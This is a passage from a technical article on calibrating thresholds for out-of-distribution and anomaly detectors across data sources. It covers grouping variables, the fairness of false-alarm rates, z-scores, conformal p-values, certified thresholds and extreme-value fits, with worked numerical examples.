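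Maximum softmax has a different weakness, because it depends on how common each class was in training. Suppose 90% of the training images belong to class A and 10% to class B. If the network learns the correct probabilities, the difference between the two logits includes $\log 9$, or about 2.2, in favour of A. Take one image from each class, both clear enough that the correct logit would lead by 3 if the classes were equally common. The lead is then 5.2 for the image from A and 0.8 for the image from B, giving probabilities of 99% and 69%. A detector that flags images with a maximum probability below 70% would flag the image from B only because its class is rarer.

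These effects help explain the unequal false-alarm rates that Guarrera and colleagues found across image classes. They also mean that retraining the classifier on a different mix of classes can change the scores even if its accuracy hardly changes.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Thresholds assume that an input always gets the same score. Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, can break this assumption. During training, it rescales each internal value $z$ by the mean and standard deviation of that value across the batch of inputs being processed together:

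$$z' = \frac{z - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}} .$$

In normal use, the network should replace these two numbers with fixed averages saved from training. But software may leave the network in training mode by mistake, and some methods deliberately recompute the numbers to adapt to new data. In both cases, an input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch.

Suppose an input has an internal value of 3. In a batch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its rescaled value is 2. If half the batch comes from a brighter camera whose values average 5, the batch mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to about 2.2, so the same input's rescaled value falls to 0. A batch in which every input has the same fault can look normal, because rescaling removes any shift they share.

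Fixed averages make each source's scores repeatable, which per-source thresholds require, but they do not make scores from different sources alike. An operator can check repeatability by scoring the same input alone, alongside others from its own source, and alongside inputs from a different source. The three scores should be equal apart from tiny rounding differences.

Other detectors depend on the batch by design. A typicality test flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood, so it can detect the house-number images to which Glow gave high likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies the test to the average likelihood of groups of 2, 10 or 25 images. Larger groups have more stable averages, just as longer texts do, but the test gives only one result for the whole group.

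Mixing sources in a group can hide anomalies. Glow's average score for ordinary photographs is 3.46, so an image of a house number scoring 2.4 would stand out on its own. If it is grouped with a noisy image scoring 4.5, their average is 3.45, and both would pass the test. Each group should therefore contain inputs from only one source, and calibration groups should be the same size as the groups tested in use.

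## Deciding what counts as a source and how to share out the false alarms

Scores for ordinary inputs vary with the scanner, the microphone, the kind of text and other factors. Before calculating separate thresholds, an operator must choose which property of an input determines its threshold. The operator must also choose what the thresholds should make equal across sources, because the same total number of false alarms can be divided among the sources in many ways.

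### Choosing the grouping variable

The variable used to define sources must be known when the input arrives. A scan's file usually records the scanner, but a diagnosis made a week later comes too late for choosing the scan's threshold.

The variable used to define sources should also explain differences in ordinary scores. If a pump sounds the same every day, setting a separate threshold for each day of the week gives seven noisier estimates of one number. An operator can test a variable by applying the pooled threshold to ordinary inputs and comparing the false-alarm rates of its groups. If the variable is a good one, the rates differ widely between groups and only slightly within them. Box size alone failed this test in Lee, Park and Kang's driving scenes.

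Published comparisons can exaggerate the benefit of grouping. *READER* (2026), which describes a detector of machine-written text, finds that most existing detectors lose accuracy when a single threshold replaces a separate one for each domain. But the paper chooses the thresholds that are most accurate on the test data. Separate thresholds chosen that way can never do worse than a shared one, so only the size of the loss is informative.

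Each group also needs enough data, and combining variables quickly splits the data into small groups. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, point out that the number of groups is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Five variables with four values each give 1,024 groups, so 10,000 calibration inputs would leave fewer than ten per group on average.

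Finally, an anomaly should not change which group an input belongs to. Suppose an operator groups recordings of a motor by measured speed, with a threshold of 0.7 at full speed and 1.4 at low speed, where normal recordings have higher errors. A failing bearing slows the motor and raises the error to 1.1. That would trigger an alarm at full speed, but the fault has moved the recording into the low-speed group, where it passes. Grouping by the speed the controller requested avoids this problem.

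Any group computed from an input's content, such as a predicted class or a cluster, has this weakness to some degree. *MoSEs* (2025), another detector of machine-written text, selects groups of sample texts and then learns to predict a threshold from a text's features. The threshold can adapt to finer differences between texts, but whatever makes a text unusual may also loosen its threshold. The method also learns from labelled examples of both human and machine writing, and an operator looking for unknown anomalies seldom has equivalent examples.

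### Searching for groups that nobody listed

An operator may not know which variable matters, so Zhou and Sesia's method, designed mainly for classification, has a version for outlier detection that picks one from a list. It treats each calibration input in turn as if it were new, ranks its score among the others and records whether it would raise a false alarm. For each variable, it then finds the group with the highest false-alarm rate. If the highest of these rates across all the variables is significantly above the target, the method selects the variable it came from and compares the new input only with calibration inputs from the same group. In the example with five variables, this would leave about 2,500 inputs per group instead of ten. The selection also uses the new input, which allows Zhou and Sesia to prove that the false-alarm rate stays within the target for the selected groups.

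The search tests only for false-alarm rates above the target, so it can miss a source whose threshold is too loose. If a source like C sends 10% of the traffic and never raises a false alarm, the other sources need an average rate of only 5.6% to bring the total to 5%, and a test for excessive false alarms might well miss so small an excess.

Clustering needs no list of variables. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) compared two sets of thresholds for telling real faces from fakes. One set was for 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity, and the other was for clusters of similar-looking faces. They chose the thresholds on validation images to maximize accuracy on the worst group or cluster. The table shows the results on test images for two networks.

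| Thresholds | Worst group's accuracy, MobileNetV3 | Groups no worse off | Worst group's accuracy, Xception | Groups no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all | 91.7% | | 92.9% | |
| By gender and ethnicity | 89.9% | 6 of 14 | 87.0% | 2 of 14 |
| By cluster | 91.9% | 9 of 14 | 92.6% | 0 of 14 |

The thresholds for the 14 groups lowered the figure they were meant to raise. The search could always have kept the original threshold, so this can't have happened on the validation images, and the gain there failed to carry over to new images. Small groups or differences between the two sets of images could explain it. The group labels were also uncertain, because another classifier had predicted each person's gender and ethnicity. Clusters did better than these groups but hardly improved on a single threshold. With Xception, all 14 groups lost accuracy.

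It may be wiser to test whether a badly served group exists before trying to define one. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, developed such a test for models that predict risks. They train several models on part of the data to predict where the risk model errs. They sort the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first, and add up the actual errors in that order. If the risk model is wrong about some group, the sum climbs steeply at the start. They simulate outcomes to see how far the sum would climb by chance.

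In simulations, this test was up to twice as likely to detect a problem as tests that sort cases into bins. It also detected that a hospital's model overestimated readmission risk, apparently for a small group of patients. The number of contacts a patient had with the hospital was among the most useful variables for identifying this group.

The test could be adapted to alarms by replacing the predicted risk with the target of 5% and the outcome with whether an ordinary input raised an alarm. Suppose there are 2,000 held-out ordinary inputs, and the 100 ranked highest raise 20 alarms instead of the expected 5. That would suggest an unlisted group, subject to the simulation. The models should use only variables that describe an input's origin, such as device, time or language. If they also used the score, they would simply predict alarms for inputs with high scores.

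### When a whole source is anomalous

Per-source calibration assumes that the calibration inputs from each source are ordinary. If one of 20 pumps had a worn bearing from the start, the wear would look normal for that pump, as in the earlier example of standardisation.

Suppose healthy pumps have scores with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a worn pump has a mean of 1.6 with the same standard deviation. The threshold for a healthy pump is 1.33, which flags 91% of the worn pump's recordings. A threshold set from the worn pump's own scores would be 1.93 and would flag 5% of them, the rate intended for a healthy pump.

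The remedy is a second test that compares sources instead of inputs. For each source, the operator calculates a few summary statistics, such as the mean, median and 95th percentile of its scores, and compares them with those of similar sources. If the means of the 19 healthy pumps have a standard deviation of 0.05, the worn pump's mean is 12 standard deviations above their average. The operator should then keep using the healthy pumps' threshold for the worn pump until someone has inspected it.

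An ordinary significance test between two sources would be too sensitive for this purpose. With 10,000 recordings from each pump, it would detect trivial differences between almost any two healthy pumps. It is more useful to test whether a source differs from healthy sources by more than they differ from each other. The number of sources limits this test, however many recordings each supplies. For example, if 20 pumps are all healthy and otherwise alike, each has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest mean.

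The second test is weak when sources legitimately differ. In the three-source example, the means were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4, so a faulty source with a mean of 1.6 would hardly stand out. Comparing only machines of the same model under the same load helps. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of whether two samples have the same distribution after accounting for known conditions. An operator could use it here with load as the condition. If every pump has the same fault, comparing pumps will not reveal it, and the operator needs other evidence, such as an inspection.

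### Origins that users declare themselves

A form may ask users for their language, industry or type of device. If the answer determines the threshold, anyone who wants to avoid being flagged can give the answer with the loosest threshold.

In the three-source example with separate thresholds, an input from C that scores 1.0 raises an alarm because C's threshold is 0.66. If the sender claims to belong to B, B's threshold of 1.73 applies and the input passes. In the earlier case where C's anomalies have a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this false claim cuts the detection rate from over 99% to practically zero. The pooled threshold of 1.45 would have missed these anomalies too, but with separate thresholds the operator believes that C is protected.

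The safest grouping variables are those the sender can't easily change, such as a verified account or a device authenticated by a cryptographic key. If the sender only declares a source, comparing its average score with that source's mean can again help. An account declared as B that averages 1.0 over 25 requests is ten standard errors below B's mean of 1.4, if the requests are independent. Low scores raise no alarms on individual inputs, so the operator has to look for this mismatch separately.

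Software could also infer the origin from the content and apply the stricter threshold whenever the inferred and declared origins disagree. This causes more false alarms for honest users whose origin it infers wrongly, and a determined attacker can imitate the content too. A cap on all thresholds limits the damage from a falsely declared origin but raises the false-alarm rate for sources that need looser thresholds. With a cap of 1.5, B's false-alarm rate would be 31%.

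### Who should bear the false alarms

Once the groups are settled, the most common goal is to give them all the same false-alarm rate. This requires only ordinary data, and it keeps the overall rate steady when the traffic mix changes. It is also fairer, because under the pooled threshold a customer in B would have 40% of their routine requests flagged, while a customer in A would rarely have any flagged.

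*FairReL* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, judges fairness mainly by how far each group's false-alarm rate deviates from the overall rate. Its reasons are that real faces vastly outnumber fakes in use and that the harmful error is to flag a real face as fake. Both reasons apply to many OOD detectors, though in some settings, such as radiotherapy, a missed anomaly can be worse than a false alarm.

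Unequal burdens can be measured as differences or as ratios, and the two may move in opposite directions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* applies screening rules to census data and compares the groups with the most and the fewest matches on average. When an alert required three matches, the rules flagged 69.6% of the first group and 16.9% of the second, a ratio of 4.1. When it required seven, the rates were 7.7% and 0.1%. The difference shrank from 53 percentage points to under 8, but the ratio grew to 107.1. This larger ratio is fragile because the published figures imply that the lower rate represents one person out of 1,399.

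Privacy rules may prevent an operator from knowing which group each person belongs to. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) counts each person towards every group in proportion to the probability that they belong to it. This can hide much of a disparity. Suppose two equally large groups have false-alarm rates of 2% and 10%, and each person has an 80% probability of belonging to one group and 20% of belonging to the other. If these probabilities are accurate and alarms depend only on the true group, the estimated rates are 4.6% and 7.4%, so a gap of 8 percentage points looks like one of about 3. The denominator of each rate also includes people whose behaviour really is anomalous, but this hardly matters when anomalies are rare.

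An operator might instead want the same detection rate for every source, so that patients in one hospital are as well protected as those in another. This requires known anomalies from every source that resemble future ones. Equal rates can also come from making some sources worse off, which is known as levelling down. As a check for this, the last column for each network in Brown and Russell's results gives the number of groups whose accuracy did not fall.

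Equal error rates still don't make an alarm equally believable in every source. Let $p$ be the share of a source's inputs that are anomalous, $r$ its false-alarm rate, $d$ its detection rate and $v$ the share of its alarms that are real. Then

$$r = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot d .$$

If two sources have different values of $p$, they can't share all three of $r$, $d$ and $v$ (unless the detector makes no false alarms or catches nothing). Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 90% at both sources. If 1% of inputs are anomalous at the first source and 0.1% at the second, about 15% of alarms are real at the first but only 1.8% at the second. Reviewers at the second source may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

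*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which 50% of group A and 30% of group B are truly positive, which corresponds to being anomalous. At a shared threshold of 0.50, the false-alarm rates are 26.7% for A and 9.3% for B, and the detection rates are 71.8% and 47.4%. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 raises its rates to 26.9% and 73.4%, close to A's. But then only about 54% of B's alarms are real, compared with 73% of A's, and B's false-alarm rate has nearly tripled with no benefit to A's members.

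### The most detections for a fixed number of false alarms

If reviewers can handle only a certain number of false alarms, a third goal is to catch as many anomalies as possible within that budget. Let source $k$ have a share $\pi_k$ of ordinary traffic and a share $q_k$ of all anomalies. Let $f_k$ and $g_k$ be the probability densities of its ID and OOD scores. With a threshold $t_k$ for each source,

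$$\text{overall false-alarm rate} = \sum_k \pi_k \int_{t_k}^{\infty} f_k(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{overall detection rate} = \sum_k q_k \int_{t_k}^{\infty} g_k(s)\,ds .$$

Lowering $t_k$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\,\pi_k f_k(t_k)$ to the false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon\,q_k g_k(t_k)$ to the detection rate. The ratio of these two amounts is the number of extra detections per unit of extra false alarms. If the ratio is 3 in one source and 1.5 in another, the operator can lower the first threshold and raise the second so that the total of false alarms stays the same and detections increase. No such exchange is left when the ratios are equal:

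$$\frac{q_k\, g_k(t_k)}{\pi_k\, f_k(t_k)} = \lambda \quad \text{for every source } k .$$

The budget determines the constant $\lambda$. The condition identifies the best thresholds if higher scores always make an anomaly more likely relative to an ordinary input. A source whose ratio never reaches $\lambda$ should raise no alarms.

Suppose two sources receive the same number of inputs and have equally frequent anomalies. Ordinary scores in both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anomaly scores have the same standard deviation, but their mean is 1 in the first source, where anomalies are subtle, and 3 in the second, where they are obvious. At thresholds $t_1$ and $t_2$, the density ratios are $e^{t_1 - 0.5}$ and $e^{3t_2 - 4.5}$, and setting them equal gives $t_1 = 3t_2 - 4$. With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the thresholds are $t_1 \approx 1.50$ and $t_2 \approx 1.83$.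 The table compares the three goals at the same false-alarm rate.

| Goal | False-alarm rates (subtle, obvious) | Detection rates (subtle, obvious) | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false-alarm rates | 5%, 5% | 26%, 91% | 58.6% |
| Equal detection rates | 9.95%, 0.05% | 38.8%, 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Most detections | 6.7%, 3.3% | 31%, 88% | 59.3% |

Equalising detection rates here lowers the rate for obvious anomalies by 52 percentage points but raises the rate for subtle ones by only 13. Maximising detections gains only 0.7 points over equal false-alarm rates and gives one source twice as many false alarms as the other.

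The source with subtle anomalies gets more of the false-alarm budget because, at equal rates, the detector already catches 91% of the obvious anomalies in the other source, and raising the rate there would catch few more. With a much smaller budget, the source with obvious anomalies should get the larger share. If the overall false-alarm rate must be 0.5%, the best rates are about 0.1% for the source with subtle anomalies and 0.9% for the other. These rates catch 37.8% of anomalies, compared with 36.1% at equal rates.

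The best split of false alarms also depends on where anomalies occur. If 90% of them came from the second source, the best false-alarm rates at the 5% budget would be 1.2% for the first source and 8.8% for the second, and the detection rate would rise from 84.7% to 86.6%. But if anomalies were in fact equally common in both sources, the same thresholds would catch 52.7% of them instead of 58.6%. The possible loss is about three times the possible gain, so equal false-alarm rates are the better default without good evidence about future anomalies.

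### Learning where to spend the alarms

Recent statistical methods try to obtain that evidence from the incoming data. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses side information, such as the group, time or place of each input, as does *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information* (2025). Sun, Sun and Zhao's method processes a large batch at once and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

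The method first gives each input a conformal p-value and divides it by a weight, which is higher where anomalies seem more frequent. An input raises an alarm if the result is small enough, so doubling a source's weight roughly doubles its false-alarm rate. The method pairs every new input with a known ordinary one that receives the same weight. If the new input is ordinary too, either member of the pair is equally likely to look more unusual. The number of ordinary partners that look more unusual than the new input and fall below the cutoff therefore estimates the number of false alarms:

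$$\text{estimated share of false alarms} = \frac{1 + \text{partners below the cutoff}}{\text{new inputs below the cutoff}} ,$$

counting only the more unusual member of each pair. With 4 partners and 100 new inputs, the estimate is 5%. Because of the 1 in the formula, a 5% target requires at least 20 alarms in a batch, so the method can't be used on single inputs as they arrive.

Sun, Sun and Zhao tested the method on recorded network traffic with 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 harmless connections, grouped by working hour. The attacks were concentrated in certain hours. At a 5% false discovery rate, the method found more attacks than one that used the same type of classifier but ignored the time, especially when attacks were a smaller share of the traffic. Attackers could move to hours when attacks are rare. The method learns its weights from each new batch, so they would adjust to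 a large shift, but a few attacks in those hours would still face a strict threshold.

The main proof assumes that ordinary inputs are interchangeable regardless of their group, which is false when ordinary inputs from different sources tend to get different scores. In the three-source example, an ordinary input from B would look more unusual than an ordinary partner from A about 92% of the time, so using partners from A would badly underestimate the false alarms among inputs from B. Sun, Sun and Zhao note that it is enough for the two members of each pair to be interchangeable when the new input is ordinary. Drawing each partner from the same source as the new input can satisfy this condition, but it requires as many spare ordinary inputs from each source as there are new inputs to test from that source.

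Learning the weights from past anomalies is riskier. In one simulation, an older method that did so worked well when the known anomalies resembled the new ones. As half of the known anomalies became less like the new ones, its detection rate fell below that of a method without weights.

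## Setting a threshold for each source

An operator who knows the source of every input and has many ordinary inputs from each can set the thresholds in several ways, which differ mainly in what they assume about the scores. A method that assumes a normal distribution needs only a mean and a standard deviation, while methods that assume no particular shape need more data. Unless stated otherwise, the target is a 5% false-alarm rate in every source.

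### Z-scores with a common cut-off

Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary scores from source $k$. The z-score of a new input from that source is

$$z = \frac{s(x) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} ,$$

and the input raises an alarm if $z$ exceeds a cut-off $c$ that all sources share. This is the same as giving source $k$ a threshold of $\mu_k + c\,\sigma_k$. In the three-source example, $c = 1.645$ gives the separate thresholds of 1.33, 1.73 and 0.66.

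Researchers in speaker verification, which checks whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker, call this correction Z-norm. The system scores each enrolled speaker against a cohort of other people, then standardises that speaker's scores by the mean and standard deviation of the cohort scores (*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, 2026). A related method, T-norm, instead scores the incoming recording against other speakers and standardises by those scores (*A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition*, 2017).

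T-norm would also work for machines that each have their own autoencoder. An operator could score a new recording with the other machines' autoencoders too. Loud background noise raises all the reconstruction errors, so it would no longer stand out after the correction. But a fault that none of the autoencoders can reconstruct would also raise all the errors, and the correction would hide it.

These corrections help only if the sources differ. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, the corrections improved identification by about 4 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate on one collection of recordings. On synthetic recordings made under uniform conditions, they had little to correct and only added estimation noise. The calibration data must also match the conditions of use. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) tested a correction that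 averages Z-norm and T-norm. It worked well on data similar to the training data but gave badly calibrated scores under unseen conditions.

The main weakness of z-scores is that the false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution. In an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, the mean and standard deviation are equal. If both are 1, the mean plus three standard deviations is 4, and 1.8% of ordinary scores ($e^{-4}$) lie above it. If the scores are normally distributed, only 0.13% lie above the mean plus three standard deviations. Two sources with the same z-score cut-off could therefore differ almost fourteenfold in their false-alarm rates.

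| Cut-off $c$ | False-alarm rate, normal scores | False-alarm rate, exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.25% |

A threshold can also flag too few inputs. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the highest possible score is only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so a cut-off 2 standard deviations above the mean would never flag anything. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found a milder case with Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text. Its scores for human texts have a long tail on the low side. A threshold at the 95th percentile of a fitted normal distribution flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of human texts instead of 5%.

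Whatever the shape of the score distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the fraction of scores that lie $c$ or more standard deviations above the mean to at most $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 10% for $c = 3$. Guaranteeing at most 5% with this bound requires a cut-off 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, which normally distributed scores would almost never reach.

Z-scores are also sensitive to anomalies in the calibration set. Suppose 100 calibration scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Replacing one of them with a score of 11 from a faulty recording raises the mean to 1.1 and the standard deviation to about 1.0, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean rises from 1.6 to about 4.1. Using the median instead of the mean, and the median distance from it instead of the standard deviation, largely avoids this. The median distance is multiplied by 1.48 to match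 the standard deviation of normally distributed scores.

### Two recent uses of z-scores

*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses a threshold of five standard deviations for ships. An autoencoder reconstructs tracks of 50 messages that give a ship's speed, course and similar data. Each source is a combination of vessel type and reported status, such as a trawler engaged in fishing. The separate thresholds were 25% and 36% below the global one for two sources in which ships mostly sail in straight lines, and 25% above it for a source in which ocean currents cause irregular movements.

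The global threshold flagged 234 of 108,220 test tracks and the separate thresholds flagged 292, but only 156 tracks were flagged by both. The paper concludes that the global threshold causes both misses and false alarms. But the tracks had no labels, so the counts show only that the two schemes disagree.

The paper assumes that the errors are roughly normal. If they are, a cut-off of five would flag about one ordinary track in 3.5 million, and practically all 292 alarms from the separate thresholds would be real. If the errors were exponential instead, the same cut-off would flag about 268 of 108,220 ordinary tracks, and most of the alarms would be false.

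Separate thresholds also can't detect an input that is unusual for its own source but ordinary for another. If a ship claims to be in transit while fishing, a shared autoencoder gives its track a low score because it has learned to copy fishing tracks well. The paper therefore also uses a separate autoencoder trained for each source. These flagged 390 tracks, including 230 of the 292 flagged by the shared autoencoder. The 160 new ones exceeded their thresholds by 71% on average, compared with 5% for the 62 that only the shared autoencoder flagged, so the new alarms are less likely to be borderline cases. Without labels, this doesn't prove they are correct.

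Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use z-scores to apply one threshold to different kinds of images. They add increasing amounts of noise to an image and have a diffusion model estimate the noise at each level. Two numbers summarise how large these estimates are and how sharply they change between levels. They then score the image by comparing these numbers with those of 80 to 150 ordinary images from the new task. The diffusion model was trained only on faces, and they do not retrain it for new tasks.

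Across 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the detector reached an average AUROC of 93.7%, though only 54.7% when it had to tell CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100. Z-scores don't affect these figures because they never change the order of scores within a task. Li and colleagues nevertheless consider them essential for using one threshold across tasks. They report the following values for ordinary images:

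| Ordinary images | Raw scores, mean (standard deviation) | Z-scores, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | −2.17 (0.78) | 0.08 (0.86) |
| House numbers | −2.45 (0.84) | −0.12 (1.06) |

If all these scores were normally distributed, a raw threshold that flagged 5% of the photographs would flag 3.1% of the house numbers. With z-scores, a shared cut-off of 1.645 would flag 3.4% of the photographs and 4.8% of the house numbers. The benefit is small here because the raw scores were already similar. Li and colleagues chose their reference images to cover the range of ordinary images instead of sampling at random. This choice may suit a distance score, but it can bias the mean and standard deviation used for the z-scores.

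### Empirical quantiles

An operator can set each source's threshold at the 95th percentile of its calibration scores without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. This works for skewed scores, and a single extreme calibration score hardly changes the threshold. If the scores are normal, however, this method needs about twice as many calibration inputs as a z-score to set an equally precise threshold, and nearly four times as many for a 1% false-alarm rate.

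With few inputs, however, the obvious rule tends to set the threshold too low. Suppose a source has 20 calibration scores and the operator takes the 19th lowest as the threshold, because 19 is 95% of 20. The score of a new ordinary input is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 positions below, between or above those 20. Two of those positions are above the threshold, so the expected false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 scores and the 950th lowest as the threshold, the expected rate is 51/1,001, or 5.1%, which is close enough to the 5% target.

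### Conformal p-values within each source

Conformal p-values correct this error exactly. For a new input $x$ from a source with $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1} ,$$

where # stands for "the number of". The input raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate.

The proof requires only that the $n$ calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, which means that every order of the $n + 1$ scores is equally likely. Independent inputs from the same source satisfy this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on, so its rank $R$ from the top takes each value from 1 to $n + 1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. Since $p = R/(n+1)$, an alarm occurs exactly when $R \le \alpha(n+1)$. The number of ranks that satisfy this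 is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, so

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

Ties can only raise $p$ and so make alarms rarer.

Suppose a pump has 19 calibration scores, and the two highest are 1.31 and 1.27. A new recording with a score of 1.40 exceeds all 19, so $p = 1/20 = 0.05$ and it raises an alarm. A recording with a score of 1.29 has one calibration score above it, so $p = 2/20 = 0.10$ and it passes. The threshold is therefore the highest calibration score, and a new ordinary recording has exactly a 5% chance of exceeding it.

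With 18 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so no input can raise an alarm at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The minimum is 19 scores for a 5% rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Adding scores beyond the minimum at first pushes the false-alarm rate below the target. With 38 scores, the threshold is still the highest score, and the rate is 1/39, or 2.6%. With 39, the threshold becomes the second-highest score, and the rate returns to 5%.

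The same rule can give a threshold directly. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) sort the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest and take the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, to set error margins around predictions. With 1,000 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 951st score instead of the 950th.

Computing p-values separately within each group is called the Mondrian form of the method, and its guarantee holds for every source. If the operator pooled the calibration scores instead, the p-values would be valid for the mixture, but source B in the three-source example would still have a false-alarm rate of about 40%.

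Exchangeability fails if the calibration inputs come from winter and the new ones from summer, or if the detector was trained on the calibration inputs. Cleaning the calibration set can also break it. Removing faulty recordings is correct, but if odd recordings of healthy pumps are removed too, similar recordings will later push the false alarm rate above the target.

P-values put all sources on a common scale, but their resolution depends on the number of calibration scores. A source with 19 calibration scores can never have a p-value below 0.05, while one with 999 can reach 0.001. Reviewers who handle the lowest p-values first would therefore reach the small source only after every input from the large source with a p-value below 0.05. Within a source, all scores above the highest calibration score get the same p-value, so it helps to show reviewers the z-score as well.

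### Thresholds certified with a stated confidence

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and its threshold may be too low. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, illustrate this with many researchers who each collect their own data. The false alarm rate is right on average across researchers, but those with unlucky calibration sets keep getting too many false alarms.

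If the threshold is the $l$-th highest of $n$ independent calibration scores from a continuous distribution, its true false-alarm rate follows a Beta$(l, n+1-l)$ distribution, with mean $l/(n+1)$. For the pump with 19 scores, the mean is 5%, but the rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%, so two or three of every 20 such pumps would typically have more than twice the intended rate.

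An operator may instead want to be 95% confident that the threshold in use has a rate of at most $\alpha$. The simplest way is to use the highest calibration score. Let $q$ be the unknown score that a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs exceeds. The highest calibration score is too low only if all $n$ calibration scores lie below $q$. Each does so with probability $1 - \alpha$, so for independent inputs the probability of this failure is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping it to at most $\delta$ requires

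$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1 - \alpha)} .$$

The inequality reverses in the last step because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative. With $\delta = 0.05$, a 5% rate needs 59 inputs, a 1% rate needs 299 and a 0.1% rate needs 2,995. These are about three times the conformal minimums.

With more data, setting the threshold at the highest score is stricter than necessary. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use the Beta distribution to search for the least strict threshold that still has the required confidence. The table compares these thresholds with the conformal ones for a 5% rate.

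| Calibration inputs | Conformal threshold | Chance that its rate exceeds 5% | Threshold certified with 95% confidence | Average rate of certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 38% | None | |
| 59 | 3rd highest | 43% | Highest | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 44% | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 48% | 39th highest | 3.9% |

Certifying a threshold reduces the share of anomalies it catches, especially when there is little data. If ordinary and anomalous scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the anomalous mean is three standard deviations higher, a threshold with exactly 5% false alarms catches 91% of anomalies. A threshold set at the highest of 59 ordinary scores catches about three quarters on average. With 1,000 ordinary inputs, the loss is small.

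More data also brings the conformal threshold's false-alarm rate closer to its 5% target, although the chance of exceeding 5% stays near one half. Janga and Zhan show this on human-written texts of 50 tokens by repeatedly drawing calibration sets from a larger pool and measuring the false-alarm rate on fixed test texts. With 100 calibration texts, the middle 95% of the rates for one detector ran from 1.9% to 9.8%, close to the 1.6% to 9.9% that the Beta distribution gives. With 1,000 texts, they ran from 4.2% to 6.4%. An operator who can tolerate such deviations has little need for certification.

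Certified thresholds require independent inputs, a stricter condition than exchangeability, so 59 clips from one recording are not enough. The confidence applies to each source separately. If each of 20 certified thresholds has exactly 95% confidence, one can be expected to fail. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, the operator can set $\delta = 0.05/20$, which raises the minimum number of inputs per source for a 5% rate from 59 to 117.

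The operator must choose the target rate before seeing the alarms or use a bound that covers all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues obtain such a bound by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. No input could then trigger an alarm at a target rate of 0.1%.

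### Extreme-value fits for rare alarms

A busy source may need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or 0.01%, but few operators have thousands of checked inputs from each source. Extreme-value methods estimate the thresholds for such low rates by fitting a curve to the highest calibration scores and extending it. They rely on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which implies that for most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale $\beta$ and shape $\xi$.

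If $N$ of $n$ calibration scores exceed $u$, the estimated share of ordinary scores above a threshold $t$ is

$$\frac{N}{n} \left( 1 + \xi\,\frac{t - u}{\beta} \right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Setting this share equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi} \left[ \left( \frac{n \alpha}{N} \right)^{-\xi} - 1 \right] ,$$

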